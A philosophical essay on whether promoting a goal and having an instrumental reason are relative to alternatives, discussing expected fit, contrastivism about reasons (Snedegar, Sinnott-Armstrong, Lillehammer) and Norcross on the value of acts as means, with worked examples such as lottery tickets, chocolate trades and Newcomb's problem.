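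We could then say φ rather than ψ promotes a goal if the world that would result from φ fits the goal better than the world that would result from ψ. This works for Agatha's pill, but Sharadin and Dellsén show that it fails in the simplest lottery case. If you want $100 and spend $1 on a ticket, you will almost certainly lose, so in the most similar world where you buy the ticket, you are a dollar poorer. If we measured promotion by fit alone, buying the ticket would set back your goal.

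In his 2014 paper, Sharadin therefore accepted both ways of promoting a goal. Sharadin and Dellsén restate his account in contrastive form:

φ rather than ψ promotes G if and only if φ would lead to a world that fits G better than ψ would, or pr(G | φ) > pr(G | ψ).

The lottery ticket passes the second test and Agatha's pill passes the first. But Sharadin noticed that this account has a strange result. Suppose someone wants six bars of chocolate and already has five. She can trade four of them for a bet that gives her a slightly better chance of getting five new ones. The bet will probably leave her with one bar, yet it counts as promoting her goal. Sharadin defended this result by saying that there are two separate ways to advance a goal, and one act may advance it in one way while setting it back in the other. He compared the gambler to an activist whose calls for pollution controls make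 such controls less likely. In his view, the activist still promotes environmental responsibility because she adds one more voice in its favour.

Sharadin and Dellsén give up this defence for two reasons. The first is that promotion should come in degrees, since the strength of an instrumental reason presumably depends on how much the act promotes the goal. (Schroeder denies this, but they note that few have followed him.) Somebody who wants chocolate gets much more help from a bar than from one of a million tickets in a lottery for a bar. On this account, both promote her desire, but we have no way to compare how much. We could combine the increase in fit with the increase in probability, but there are infinitely many ways to weight the two, and we are unlikely to be able to tell by intuition which is right.

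The second reason comes from what they call mixed cases, in which fit and probability conflict. Annie wants 100 bars of chocolate.

- In the first case she has 49 bars, and can trade them all for one of the 100 tickets in a lottery with a prize of 100 bars. The trade raises her chance of getting 100 bars from 0 to 1%.
- In the second case she has no chocolate but holds 49 of the 100 tickets, and can trade them all for a single bar. The trade improves the fit, since she would otherwise probably end up with nothing.

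On the "more fit or more probability" account, each trade promotes Annie's goal, which Sharadin and Dellsén call absurd. This is even clearer in contrastive terms. In the first case, making the trade rather than refusing it promotes her goal because the trade gives her a better chance. But refusing the trade rather than making it also promotes her goal, because 49 bars fit her desire better than none. An account meant to compare two acts shouldn't rank each above the other.

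Sharadin and Dellsén solve both problems with a single measure. They first group possible worlds into outcomes, so that all the worlds in an outcome fit the goal equally well. They then give each outcome o a number F(o, G) between 0 and 1. An outcome that completely frustrates the goal gets 0, one that completely achieves it gets 1, and a better fit always gets a higher number. The expected fit of an act is the average of these numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent does the act:

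EF(φ, G) = Σ pr(o | φ) × F(o, G)

The symbol Σ means that we add up the results for all the possible outcomes. The definition of promotion is then:

φ rather than ψ promotes G if and only if EF(φ, G) > EF(ψ, G).

Sharadin had earlier considered a single measure and pointed out that we can't multiply the fit of a goal by its probability of success, because every impossible goal would then score 0. Expected fit avoids this by giving each partial success its own probability and value. Suppose Agatha has 100 desires and a goal whose fit we measure by the share of those desires that go unsatisfied. A pill that is certain to leave 51 unsatisfied has an expected fit of 0.51, and one that is certain to leave 50 unsatisfied has 0.50. Taking the first rather than the second promotes her goal, even though neither can achieve it.

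An account based on expected fit could use a fixed baseline instead of a contrast. Sharadin and Dellsén reject this because the old problems would return. For example, if Bertie's expected fit is already high because he will probably train regularly, sporadic training would lower it.

### The chocolate cases

Sharadin and Dellsén don't say exactly what numbers F should give to Annie's chocolate. The simplest choice is to divide the number of bars by 100, so that no bars score 0, 49 bars score 0.49 and 100 bars score 1. In the first case, Annie can keep her 49 bars or trade them for a 1% chance of 100:

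EF(keep the bars) = 1 × 0.49 = 0.49

EF(trade for a ticket) = (0.01 × 1) + (0.99 × 0) = 0.01

In the second, she can keep her 49 tickets or trade them for one bar:

EF(keep the tickets) = (0.49 × 1) + (0.51 × 0) = 0.49

EF(trade for a bar) = 1 × 0.01 = 0.01

Refusing the trade rather than making it promotes Annie's goal in both cases. Contrastive probabilism gets only the second case right. In the first, it implies that giving up 49 bars for a ticket with a 1% chance of winning promotes her goal, because keeping the 49 bars gives her no chance of having 100.

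Another of Sharadin and Dellsén's characters, Bart, also wants 100 bars, but he has none and only $1 to spend. He can buy one bar or one ticket in the same kind of lottery, which gives him a 1% chance of 100 bars. They use the case to show that either purchase is better than buying nothing. On this measure of fit, the sure bar and the ticket both score 0.01, so neither promotes Bart's goal rather than the other. Contrastive probabilism favours the ticket because it is the only way he could get all 100 bars.

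| Choice | Expected fit | Contrastive probabilism favours | "More fit or more probability" favours | Expected fit favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 49 bars, or take a 1% chance of 100 | 0.49 or 0.01 | The 1% chance | Each over the other | Keeping the bars |
| Keep a 49% chance of 100 bars, or take one bar | 0.49 or 0.01 | Keeping the 49% chance | Each over the other | Keeping the 49% chance |
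| Buy one bar, or a 1% chance of 100 | 0.01 or 0.01 | The 1% chance | Each over the other | Neither |

The bar and the ticket no longer tie if F is not linear. Suppose the first few bars matter most to Bart, so we use the square root of bars/100 for F. One bar now scores 0.1, while the ticket still scores 0.01. If the last few bars matter most, we might use the square of bars/100. One bar then scores 0.0001, so the ticket scores higher.

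The answers in Annie's cases depend much less on the measure of fit. In the first case, refusing the trade promotes her goal as long as 49 bars score more than 0.01. They score about 0.24 with the square and 0.7 with the square root. In the second, refusing promotes her goal as long as one bar scores less than 0.49. Sharadin and Dellsén conclude that Annie's measure of fit would have to be very peculiar to reverse either answer.

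But some ordinary people have peculiar measures. If Annie needs 100 bars to enter a competition and has no use for fewer, any number below 100 scores 0, and trading 49 bars for a 1% chance of 100 does promote her goal. For a goal like this, expected fit equals the probability of success, so Sharadin and Dellsén's account gives the same answers as contrastive probabilism. Their objection to probabilism therefore depends on goals that an agent can partly achieve.

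Sharadin and Dellsén prefer to let F vary between agents. Two people may each want 100 bars and have 49, but one may care much more about getting the other 51. They add that their argument also works if F is the same for everyone, as long as some increases in how well an outcome matches a goal add less to its fit than others do.

Elson objects that expected fit rules out all-or-nothing goals and goals with an "uncanny valley", where complete success and complete failure are both better than getting halfway. He is right if F has to match how closely an outcome resembles what the agent wants. But if F can vary with what she cares about, the account handles the competition case well, even though the goal there is all-or-nothing.

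The valley is harder to handle, because complete frustration has to score 0, the lowest possible score. An example from Sharadin could serve as a valley. A demon will kill you if any of your desires is satisfied, but the more of them are satisfied, the less painful your death. You want none of your desires satisfied, but if you can't have that, you want as many satisfied as possible. Having just one satisfied closely resembles having none satisfied, but it is the worst outcome in terms of what you care about, so it should score 0.

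If F has to follow what the agent cares about, however, we can't tell whether Agatha's pill promotes her impossible goal just by counting the desires it frustrates. We also need to know whether she cares about near misses, which is very close to DiPaolo and Behrends's question of whether she has the neighbouring desire for as few satisfied desires as possible. If she doesn't care about near misses, every available outcome scores 0, and the pill doesn't promote her goal. Similarly, if the traveller only cares about the sunset, reaching Saskatchewan scores 0. Elson's objection then fails, but so does any argument that half a trip must promote a goal because it is half of what the agent wants.

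The numbers are also often hard to assign. DiPaolo and Behrends point out that Sharadin explains fit only with desires for quantities of something, and they expect other desires to cause more difficulty. Sharadin discusses someone who wants a cup of coffee and may get either instant or locally roasted arabica. Whether the arabica fits better depends on whether she wanted good coffee or just coffee, and she may not find out until she gets the instant. Even if she knows that she prefers the arabica, to calculate expected fit she must also know how much better it fits. A 50% chance of arabica beats a sure cup of instant if the arabica scores 1 and the instant 0.4, but not if the instant scores 0.6. We could choose the number by asking which gamble she would prefer, but then we would be using her preferences to work out what promotes her goal, rather than the other way round.

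### How much an act promotes a goal

Expected fit gives Sharadin and Dellsén a simple measure of degree. The degree to which φ rather than ψ promotes a goal is proportional to the difference in expected fit:

EF(φ, G) − EF(ψ, G)

If Bart can get ten bars for his $1, buying them rather than nothing promotes his goal by 0.10 on the linear measure, while buying one bar rather than nothing promotes it by only 0.01. The chocolate bar and the one-in-a-million ticket are now easy to compare too. If the goal is a single bar, getting the bar rather than nothing promotes it by 1, and getting the ticket rather than nothing promotes it by 0.000001.

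Sharadin and Dellsén say that we could use the ratio of the two values, or its logarithm, instead of the difference. They point out that philosophers have proposed similar measures of how strongly a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis, and they see no theoretical reason to prefer one measure of promotion to another.

The choice makes no difference when we compare several acts with the same alternative, as long as the alternative's expected fit is above 0. Whatever has the largest difference also has the largest ratio. But the measures can disagree when the alternatives differ. Treat finishing the marathon as all-or-nothing, so that Bertie's expected fit is his chance of finishing:

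| Comparison | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sporadic training rather than none | 0.20 − 0.001 = 0.199 | 0.20 ÷ 0.001 = 200 |
| Regular training rather than sporadic | 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 | 0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75 |

If we measure promotion by the difference in the probability of success, moving from sporadic to regular training promotes Bertie's goal more than moving from no training to sporadic training does. The ratio of the probabilities reverses this ranking, because moving from no training to sporadic training makes success 200 times as likely, while moving from sporadic to regular training makes it not quite five times as likely. The 200-fold increase sounds more impressive, which gives some support to the ratio measure.

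But the difference seems better if the degree of promotion is supposed to measure how strong a reason is. Suppose finishing is worth £1,000 to Bertie and he doesn't mind risk. He should then pay up to £199 to train sporadically rather than not at all, and up to £750 to train regularly rather than sporadically. The ratio is also undefined when the alternative has an expected fit of 0, as in the simplest chocolate cases, where Bart's alternative is to buy nothing. In those cases, we can't use it to show that ten bars promote his goal more than one does.

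### Which probabilities?

The probabilities in the formula could be objective chances or subjective probabilities, which depend on how things seem to somebody. Sharadin and Dellsén think both readings are equally good, but for different questions. We can use objective chances to work out what in fact promotes a goal, and subjective probabilities to work out what promotes it from some person's point of view.

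If a woman mistakes petrol for gin, pouring it rather than leaving her glass empty doesn't in fact promote getting a gin and tonic, but from her point of view it does. Someone who knows what is in the bottle would disagree with her, but they don't contradict each other because they are using different information.

Sharadin and Dellsén match these two kinds of promotion with two kinds of reason. An objective reason counts in favour of an act, and a subjective reason counts in favour of it from somebody's point of view. Philosophers who think that only objective reasons are genuine can use this account, and so can those who think that only subjective ones are. The subjective reading may need to be broader than theirs, since the coffee drinker can be wrong about how well a cup would fit her desire as well as about her chances of getting it.

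Defining promotion also requires choosing how to connect the act with its outcomes. The formula uses pr(o | φ), the probability of an outcome *given that* the agent does φ. This can be high because φ causes the outcome or because φ is a sign of something else that does. Sharadin and Dellsén base Bertie's numbers on the fact that people who train regularly finish marathons more often than people who don't. But suppose some people have a heart condition that makes them less likely both to train and to finish. Part of the gap between the two groups would then come from the condition. Knowing that Bertie trains would still be good evidence that he will finish, but training would raise his chance of finishing by less than the gap between the groups.

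Sharadin and Dellsén note that the formula becomes causal if we replace pr(o | φ) with the probability that o *would* come about if the agent did φ. This restores something Lin wanted when he required an act to *cause* a rise in probability. The main formula is called evidential, and choosing between the two versions is the same as choosing between evidential and causal decision theory.

The standard example of the disagreement is Newcomb's problem. You can take only a closed box, or take both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected you to take both.

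Suppose your goal is to have all $1,001,000, that fit is the share of this sum you get, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time. On the evidential version:

EF(take only the closed box) = 0.99 × (1,000,000 ÷ 1,001,000) ≈ 0.989

EF(take both) = (0.99 × (1,000 ÷ 1,001,000)) + (0.01 × 1) ≈ 0.011

On the evidential version, taking only the closed box rather than both promotes your goal. On the causal version, your choice can't change what is in the closed box. Whatever the probability that it is full, taking both adds $1,000 and raises the expected fit by about 0.001, so taking both rather than only the closed box promotes your goal. Sharadin and Dellsén don't choose between the versions, but use the evidential one in their examples for simplicity. The two versions agree in the button and chocolate cases because the agent's choice is linked to the outcome only through what it causes.

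## Are reasons for acting also relative to alternatives?

If promotion is contrastive, and promoting a goal gives an agent a reason to act, then at least some reasons should be contrastive too. Bertie would have a reason to train sporadically rather than not at all, but no reason to train sporadically rather than regularly. Snedegar goes further and argues that all reasons are contrastive. On this view, which he calls contrastivism about reasons, a consideration is a reason for an act only relative to some set of alternatives.

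The idea comes from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who noticed that ordinary claims about reasons change with the comparison. Suppose it is your friend Julia's birthday. That is a reason to bake her a chocolate cake rather than a meatloaf, but not rather than a lemon cake. This is puzzling if a reason is just a fact that favours an act, because the birthday does seem to favour baking a chocolate cake. Sinnott-Armstrong concluded that we have to specify the alternative before we can say whether a fact is a reason for an act.

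### Does "rather than" just mean "a stronger reason"?

Snedegar, in *Reason Claims and Contrastivism about Reasons*, thinks this argument is inconclusive, because people who believe in outright reasons can explain the cake example another way. Perhaps a fact is a reason for one act rather than another when it is a *stronger* reason for the first. Julia's birthday is a much stronger reason to bake a chocolate cake than a meatloaf, but an equally strong reason to bake either cake.

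Snedegar objects that "rather than" doesn't normally compare strengths. If Bob went to the shop rather than the gym, he went to the shop and not to the gym. The strength reading therefore needs a special meaning for "rather than" that applies only when we talk about reasons. Snedegar also denies that "reason" has two senses, one contrastive and one not. We can say that a sprained ankle is a reason to wear a brace, and to lift weights rather than run. "Reason" appears only once but covers both a plain claim and a contrastive one, so it presumably has a single meaning.

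He then tries reading "rather than" as "and not". Suppose you have to get to campus, which is twenty miles away, and you don't want to wear yourself out. The distance is a reason to drive rather than bike, and also a reason to bike rather than run. There are two ways to translate these claims into outright reasons:

- If "a reason for A rather than B" means "a reason for A and not a reason for B", the distance both is and isn't a reason to bike.
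- If it means "a reason for A and a reason against B", the distance is both a reason to bike and a reason not to bike.

The first translation leads to a contradiction, but the second doesn't, because one fact can count both for and against an act when two desires are involved. Snedegar borrows Jonathan Dancy's example of a man who loves talking to pretty girls but hates being snubbed by them, so a girl's looks can be a reason to approach her and a reason not to. But the traveller has only one relevant desire, to avoid exhaustion, and it is hard to see how that could make the distance count both for and against biking. A contrastivist can say the distance is a reason to bike out of {bike, run} and a reason not to bike out of {drive, bike}.

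This argument works well against the "and not" translations, but not against an improved version of the strength reading, which Snedegar credits to an anonymous referee. On this version, a fact is also a reason for A rather than B if it is a stronger reason *against* B than against A. The distance of a twenty-mile journey could then be a reason against biking and a stronger reason against running, which is probably how most people would describe it. Snedegar's only objection to this version is that it too gives "rather than" an unusual meaning, which is weak support for a theory of what reasons are.

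On what Snedegar calls shallow contrastivism, talk of reasons compares how strongly a fact favours each of several acts, but the favouring itself isn't relative to anything. On deep contrastivism, a fact favours an act only relative to alternatives. Snedegar prefers the deep view but says that his argument about "rather than" doesn't establish it.

His argument from promotion seems stronger. *Ethics and Contrastivism*, his Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, gives the example of someone who wants to help relieve hunger. She could give to a reliable charity, give to one that delivers the money only 20% of the time, or spend the money on an expensive dinner. Her goal seems to give her a reason to donate to the unreliable charity rather than buy the dinner, but not rather than donate to the reliable one. Anyone who wants to explain this with outright reasons must say when, and how much,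 donating to the unreliable charity promotes the goal outright. Every fixed baseline had problems answering that question.

### Which options go into the comparison?

The sets of alternatives in Snedegar's theory don't have to include everything the agent could do. We can ask what reasons you have out of {chocolate cake, lemon cake} even though you could also bake Julia no cake. The sets can also divide the same possibilities more or less finely. A coarse set might contain only "bake a chocolate cake" and "don't bake a chocolate cake", while a finer one might separate a German chocolate cake from a chocolate mousse cake, and a lemon cake from a meatloaf.

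Snedegar uses a well-known example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter to argue that it matters how finely the options are divided. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review an important book. She is the best person to review it, but if she accepts, she will probably never write the review, which would be bad for the author and the field. If she declines, somebody less qualified but more reliable will write it. The fact that she procrastinates is a reason to decline out of {decline, accept}. But Snedegar thinks it isn't a reason to decline out of {decline, accept and write, accept and don't write}, because accepting and writing would be best of all.

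Suppose that accepting and writing scores 1 for how well it serves the profession, declining scores 0.6, and accepting without writing scores 0. If there is a one in ten chance that she would write the review after accepting, then accepting has an average score of 0.1. Declining scores higher than accepting, but lower than accepting *and writing*. The coarse set seems more useful to someone who has to answer the invitation today, since she can accept today but can't yet make sure that she will write.

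### How different can reasons be from one set to another?

Contrastivists can explain the cakes only if a fact can be a reason for an act relative to one set and not relative to another. Snedegar points out that this creates a problem which earlier contrastivists had missed. If nothing connects the reasons in different sets, people would have to start deliberating afresh whenever an option came up or dropped out, and they plainly don't. He asks for at least three constraints:

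- **Transitivity.** If a fact gives you a reason to choose A rather than B, and also to choose B rather than C, it must give you a reason to choose A rather than C. If wanting to get in shape gives you a reason to jog to a café rather than walk, and to walk rather than drive, it also gives you a reason to jog rather than drive.
- **Reasons for an act carry over to smaller sets.** Bill's high blood pressure is a reason to order fish out of {fish, pork, beef}. If the waiter says that the pork has run out, it is still a reason to order fish out of {fish, beef}.
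- **Reasons against an act carry over to larger sets.** If Bill's blood pressure is a reason against ordering beef out of {fish, pork, beef}, it is still one when he learns that the restaurant also has salad.

Snedegar considers an apparent counterexample to the constraint about smaller sets. Suppose you want to pick the brightest of three colours, A, B and C. Because of how human vision works, A looks brighter than B only when C is present. You then seem to have a reason to pick A out of {A, B, C} but not out of {A, B}.

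The example conflates two changes. Taking C off the table changes your circumstances, including how A and B look. Leaving C on the table but asking only about A and B changes only the contrast. In the second case A still looks brighter than B, so you still have a reason to pick it. The constraint applies only when the contrast changes and the circumstances stay the same. Almost every philosopher accepts that reasons can change with the circumstances, including which options are available. Contrastivism is distinctive in claiming that they can also change when only the contrast does.

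Snedegar gives a similar reply to cases in which a new option brings new information. Suppose Bill knows that the restaurant serves salad only when a certain chef is working, and that this chef cooks beef in a heart-healthy way. Learning that salad is available then seems to remove his reason against ordering beef. Snedegar answers that Bill never had such a reason, because this chef was working, and only thought he did. The constraints hold for a fixed body of information.

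### Snedegar's definitions

So far these constraints are only things that a contrastivist would like to be true. Snedegar gets them from his definitions of reasons in terms of promotion, where Q is a set of alternatives and an objective is whatever there is to promote, such as the object of a desire:

- A fact is a reason **for** doing A out of Q if and only if there is some objective such that the fact explains why A promotes it better than *every* other alternative in Q.
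- A fact is a reason **against** doing A out of Q if and only if there is some objective such that the fact explains why *some* other alternative in Q promotes it better than A.

A fact "explains" the comparison here if it is at least part of what makes the comparison true. Snedegar can't treat a reason against A as a reason for not doing A, because "not doing A" may not be in the set of alternatives. He therefore needs a separate definition of reasons against.

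He criticises Finlay's baseline with a case about Thai food, whose numbers also illustrate the definitions. You want Thai food, and your chance of getting it is 0.9 at Thai Patio, 0.2 at Spicy Thai BBQ and 0 at Zankou Chicken. The fact in question in this case is what each restaurant serves, which explains all the differences between these chances.

| Set of alternatives | There is a reason for going to | There is a reason against going to |
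|---|---|---|
| Thai Patio (0.9), Spicy Thai BBQ (0.2) | Thai Patio | Spicy Thai BBQ |
| Spicy Thai BBQ (0.2), Zankou Chicken (0) | Spicy Thai BBQ | Zankou Chicken |
| Thai Patio (0.9), Zankou Chicken (0) | Thai Patio | Zankou Chicken |
| All three | Thai Patio | Spicy Thai BBQ and Zankou Chicken |

Transitivity holds because 0.9 is greater than 0.2 and 0.2 is greater than 0, so 0.9 is greater than 0. The reason for going to Thai Patio out of all three also holds in any smaller set that includes it, because an option that is better than all the others is also better than each of them. The reason against Zankou Chicken when the only alternative is Spicy Thai BBQ still applies when we add Thai Patio, because Spicy Thai BBQ is still available and better.

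The reverse inferences fail, as contrastivism requires. For example, there is a reason to go to Spicy Thai BBQ out of {Spicy Thai BBQ, Zankou Chicken}, but not out of {Spicy Thai BBQ, Zankou Chicken, Thai Patio}.

Snedegar's proofs don't require probabilities. He assumes only that each objective gives a transitive ranking of acts, and that if a fact explains why A ranks above B and why B ranks above C, it also explains why A ranks above C. Expected fit would give such a ranking too. He also applies transitivity within a single objective. If your desire for Thai food makes a fact a reason for A rather than B and for B rather than C, that same desire, not a separate desire to spend a lot of money, should make it a reason for A rather than C.

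To deal with coarse and fine sets, Snedegar adds that doing "B or C" can't promote an objective better than both B and C, or worse than both. Suppose you are 60% likely to choose Thai Patio, 30% likely to choose Spicy Thai BBQ and 10% likely to choose Zankou Chicken. Your chance of getting Thai food if you go to one of the last two is:

((0.30 × 0.2) + (0.10 × 0)) ÷ 0.40 = 0.15

This lies between 0 and 0.2, so there is still a reason to go to Thai Patio when we group the other two together. In general, grouping the other options preserves a reason for an act, and dividing them more finely preserves a reason against it.

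But grouping has a problem that Snedegar doesn't discuss. If the alternative to Spicy Thai BBQ is going to one of the other two restaurants, your chance of Thai food under that alternative is (0.60 × 0.9) ÷ 0.70, or about 0.77, so there is a reason against Spicy Thai BBQ. But if you were 10% likely to choose Thai Patio and 60% likely to choose Zankou Chicken, the chance would be about 0.13, and there would be a reason *for* Spicy Thai BBQ. Your reasons would then depend on your inclinations, which was one of the main complaints about the fixed baselines. A contrastivist can avoid this by using only fine sets, but would then lose Professor Procrastinate's reason to decline.

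### Why must a reason favour the best option?

Snedegar's definition of a reason for an act is surprisingly demanding. Relative to all three training programmes, Bertie's wish to finish the marathon gives him no reason to train sporadically, because regular training is better. Lin's account has the same implication, which Sharadin and Dellsén found hard to believe. Unlike Lin, Snedegar can add that Bertie has a reason to train sporadically rather than not at all. But if we compare sporadic training with everything Bertie could do, he has no reason to train sporadically, just as on Lin's account.

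Snedegar rejects the view that there is a reason for an act if it is better than *some* alternative, because the options in the middle would then have reasons both for and against them. Suppose you can jog, bike or drive fifteen miles to campus and want to get there in under an hour. Biking gives you a better chance than jogging and a worse one than driving, so the distance would be both a reason to bike and a reason not to, because of the same desire and relative to the same set of alternatives. He could avoid this by saying that there is a reason *against* an act only if every alternative is better, but then there would be no reason against biking, even though it will probably make you late.

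Ties cause a different problem. Debbie is certain to get what she wants whether she presses A or B, so pressing A is no better than pressing B, and she has no reason to press A out of {A, B, C}. Similarly, Julia's birthday is no reason to bake a chocolate cake when the alternatives include both a lemon cake and a meatloaf. Snedegar admits this is a little counterintuitive. But Debbie still has a reason to press A rather than C, a reason against pressing C, and a reason to press "A or B" out of {A or B, C}. The last is the reason that the blog post about Lin's paper allows her.

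Snedegar has good grounds for accepting the odd result about ties, because two ways of avoiding it cause other problems. The first is to count a fact as a reason for any act that does at least as well as every alternative in the set. Julia's birthday would then be a reason to bake a chocolate cake rather than a lemon cake, which contradicts Sinnott-Armstrong's example. The second is to add that the act must also do better than at least one alternative. The birthday would then be a reason to bake a chocolate cake out of {chocolate cake, lemon cake, meatloaf}, but not out of {chocolate cake, lemon cake}, so reasons would no longer carry over to smaller sets.

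Some philosophers think Snedegar's account allows too many reasons *against* acts, since an act can have a reason against it just because something else is better. Snedegar compares such a reason to an opportunity cost. He can also distinguish facts that are real criticisms of an option. If Zankou Chicken is crowded, that is a reason against going there, but it isn't a reason for going to either Thai restaurant when all three are options, because it doesn't explain why one Thai restaurant would be better than the other.

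### Who decides what the contrast is?

People rarely say "rather than" when they talk about reasons. Snedegar treats a claim such as "Julia's birthday is a reason to bake a chocolate cake" as shorthand for a comparison with alternatives that come from the conversation, often the options people have been discussing. Stressing a word can also supply the alternatives. "You have a reason to buy some *milk*" suggests a comparison with buying juice, while "you have a reason to *buy* some milk" suggests one with stealing it.

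This helps explain why it seems natural to infer "there is a reason to bike" from "there is a reason to bike rather than run". Mentioning running brings the set {bike, run} to mind, and the conclusion is true relative to that set. It is a mistake to apply the conclusion in a conversation about driving, where the alternatives are different.

We can read "this promotes my goal" in the same way. If the conversation supplies the contrast, "pressing A promotes Debbie's desire" is true when people are wondering whether she should press A or C, and false when they are wondering whether she should press A or B. Treating the sentence as shorthand can't give the outright answer that Elson wanted, because no answer holds in every conversation.

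According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrastivists disagree about what determines the relevant set of alternatives. Many appeal to the question under discussion, which linguists also use to explain stress and other features of conversation. Others could appeal to the speaker's intentions, the context of whoever is assessing the claim, or the agent's situation. Sinnott-Armstrong rejects all of these. He thinks we should suspend judgement about which set is relevant, and so about whether any claim that doesn't specify its alternatives is true.

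Letting speakers choose the alternatives freely has strange results. Suppose a speaker is considering only two options, burning down a neighbour's house while she is at work and burning it down with her inside. A contrastivist about obligation must then accept that "you ought to burn it down while she is at work" is true in that context. The encyclopedia article replies that the claim isn't obviously false once "rather than with her inside" is added, and that in any ordinary conversation the alternatives include leaving the house alone. This reply works if the ordinary alternatives count regardless of what the speaker has in mind, but it fails on the simplest view, where the speaker's intentions alone determine which alternatives count.

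Letting the agent's own deliberation fix the set of alternatives has a different drawback. Andrew Jordan argues that a good person whose pet is sick just takes it to the vet, without considering the cost or anything else she might do. If her reasons were relative to the options she was considering, there would be no set for them to be relative to. Contrastivists who fix the set in some other way avoid this problem, because they can still compare going to the vet with staying at home.

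### Is there something you really have reason to do?

Some people will feel that contrastivism leaves out what they wanted to know, even when the contrast is clear. In the encyclopedia article's example, a woman knows that she ought to take the bus rather than drive her SUV, but still asks whether she ought to take the bus. Taken literally, her question assumes that contrastivism is false, but she has a reason to ask it. She may also be able to cycle, and comparing two bad options won't help her much if there is a good one.

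Snedegar suggests that some sets of alternatives may be special. Moral reasons, for instance, might always be relative to a set that covers everything the agent can do and separates only options that differ morally. Such a set would separate running to save a drowning child from standing on the shore, but not running left foot first from running right foot first.

This lets the traveller ask what she has reason to do out of everything open to her, and get a useful answer. But it also means that any given goal supports only the option that serves it best, and supports none if two options tie for best. Different goals, such as saving time and getting some exercise, may still give her reasons to choose different options. However, if what we *really* have reason to do depends on the full set of options, then a goal gives us no real reason to do most of the acts that would help with it.

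### Objections to the book

Snedegar (2017), in *Contrastive reasons*, develops the theory further and applies it to withholding or suspending belief and intention. Lillehammer (2017), in a review also titled *Contrastive Reasons*, takes the view very seriously and calls it both "deep" and "moderate". It is deep because it concerns the favouring relation itself as well as the words we use for it. It is moderate because how well each act promotes an objective does not depend on the set of alternatives, and this connects the reasons in different sets.

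Lillehammer first asks what is at stake in saying that something is a very weak reason rather than no reason. Snedegar answers by appealing to consistency. If there were a reason in favour of a middling option, a single objective would count both for and against it. That explains why he draws the line where he does, but not why someone deciding what to do should care. If Bertie can choose any of the three programmes, he should train regularly, whether sporadic training has a weak reason in its favour or none. The distinction has more practical use when his only options are sporadic training and no training, because he then has a reason to train sporadically.

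Lillehammer also suggests that the line may be partly an ethical matter. We might refuse to count some considerations as even weak reasons because they are too offensive or ridiculous, such as a supposed reason to behead one's enemies and put their heads on sticks. Snedegar's definitions can't exclude these by themselves. If someone wants to terrify his enemies, beheading them may serve that aim better than anything else in the set of alternatives. To exclude the reason, we would have to say that this aim doesn't provide reasons.

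Another objection concerns values that we should respect or honour, and not just promote. Snedegar replies that we can rank acts by how well they respect a value. Going into a burning building to save someone respects human life more than calling the emergency services does, and calling them respects it more than walking past. A contrastive account can use this ranking just as it uses a ranking by promotion. He adds that it would be unattractive to have one kind of reason that is contrastive and another that isn't, a remark that Lillehammer dismisses as "just talk". Lillehammer's more serious point is that we also want to know how to deliberate. Someone who thinks only about promoting values may miss reasons that come from duties, even if a philosopher could later fit those duties into a ranking. This is an objection to the claim that *all* reasons are contrastive, but a much weaker one to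 a contrastive view of instrumental reasons, which do depend on how an act would affect a goal.

Lillehammer's last worry is that Snedegar says too little about objectives. Snedegar lets them be desires, values or something else, and admits that he has no account of their relative importance. The account may also be circular, because objectives are supposed to explain which reasons we have, but we may need to know our reasons, or the relevant alternatives, to say what the objectives are. Lillehammer doesn't think this would be incoherent, but it would make objectives a less convincing foundation for reasons. The risk is greatest if objectives are values and we identify what is valuable by asking what there is reason to promote. Goals seem safer, because Bertie can want to finish a marathon before anyone has listed his training programmes or worked out which he has a reason to follow.

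## Is an act's value as a means relative to alternatives too?

People often say that an act was good, or that it did some good, without mentioning anybody's reasons. The obvious way to measure this kind of value is by the difference the act makes:

value of an act as a means = value of what follows from it − value of what would have happened otherwise

This uses Finlay's baseline but compares value instead of probability. If a doctor's treatment gives ten more years of life to a patient who would otherwise die tonight, the treatment is worth ten years of life.

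Consequentialists have a particular need for such a measure. On a basic form of their view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes it, an act is right or wrong solely because of how its consequences compare with those of the agent's other options. Norcross (2008), in *Utility, Determinism, and Possibility*, asks whether consequentialists can also call an act good. He first rules out comparing the world after the act with the world before it. Suppose a terminally ill patient's suffering is getting worse, and the best drugs can only slow the increase. If his pain is now at 3 on some scale and will rise to 5 with the drugs or 9 without them, giving him the drugs is surely good, even though he ends up in more pain than before. Norcross therefore considers this account:

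An act is good if and only if the world would have been worse if the agent hadn't done it, and bad if and only if the world would have been better.

He treats harm in the same way, but considers one person's welfare instead of the value of the whole world. On this account, an act harms someone if she is worse off than she would have been without it, and benefits her if she is better off. Norcross thinks both accounts fail.

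### When somebody else would have done it

Suppose the doctor has a colleague on the ward who would have given the same treatment if she hadn't. The patient lives ten more years either way, so the difference she makes is 10 − 10 = 0, even though she cured him. The colleague didn't make any difference either, because he did nothing. The two differences add up to 0, although the patient would have died if neither doctor had been there.

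Zero is the right answer to some questions. A hospital manager who wants to know whether the ward needed both doctors that night should conclude that one would have been enough. But the patient may want to know what the treatment did for him, which requires comparing it with no treatment.

Replacing "otherwise" with one of the doctor's other options isn't enough here. Treating the patient rather than going home still makes no difference, because her colleague would have stepped in if she had gone home. To leave the patient untreated, she would have had to keep her colleague away as well, and treating the patient rather than doing that is worth ten years of life. The case has the same structure as Debbie's buttons, except that the backup is another person's act rather than the agent's own second choice.

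### Ten buttons and a burning building

In one of Norcross's cases, Button Pusher, the backup is in the agent's own character. She can push any one of ten buttons, numbered 0 to 9, and the number on the button is the number of people who will die. If she pushes nothing, ten people will die. All the buttons are equally easy to push, and she pushes 9.

Pushing 9 seems like a very bad thing to do. But the agent hates people and was inclined to push nothing and let all ten die. She chose 9 only because she also enjoys being personally involved in other people's misfortunes, and she never considered any other button. If she hadn't pushed 9, one more person would have died, so the account implies that pushing 9 was good. It also implies that she didn't harm any of the nine people she killed, since they would have died anyway.

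Norcross uses a second case to test the conclusion that an act is bad unless it is the best one available. Fire has trapped ten people in a building. The agent can bring them out one at a time, and each trip is exhausting and dangerous. She rescues nine and stops, burned and worn out. Hardly anyone would call that a bad act, although she could have rescued the tenth.

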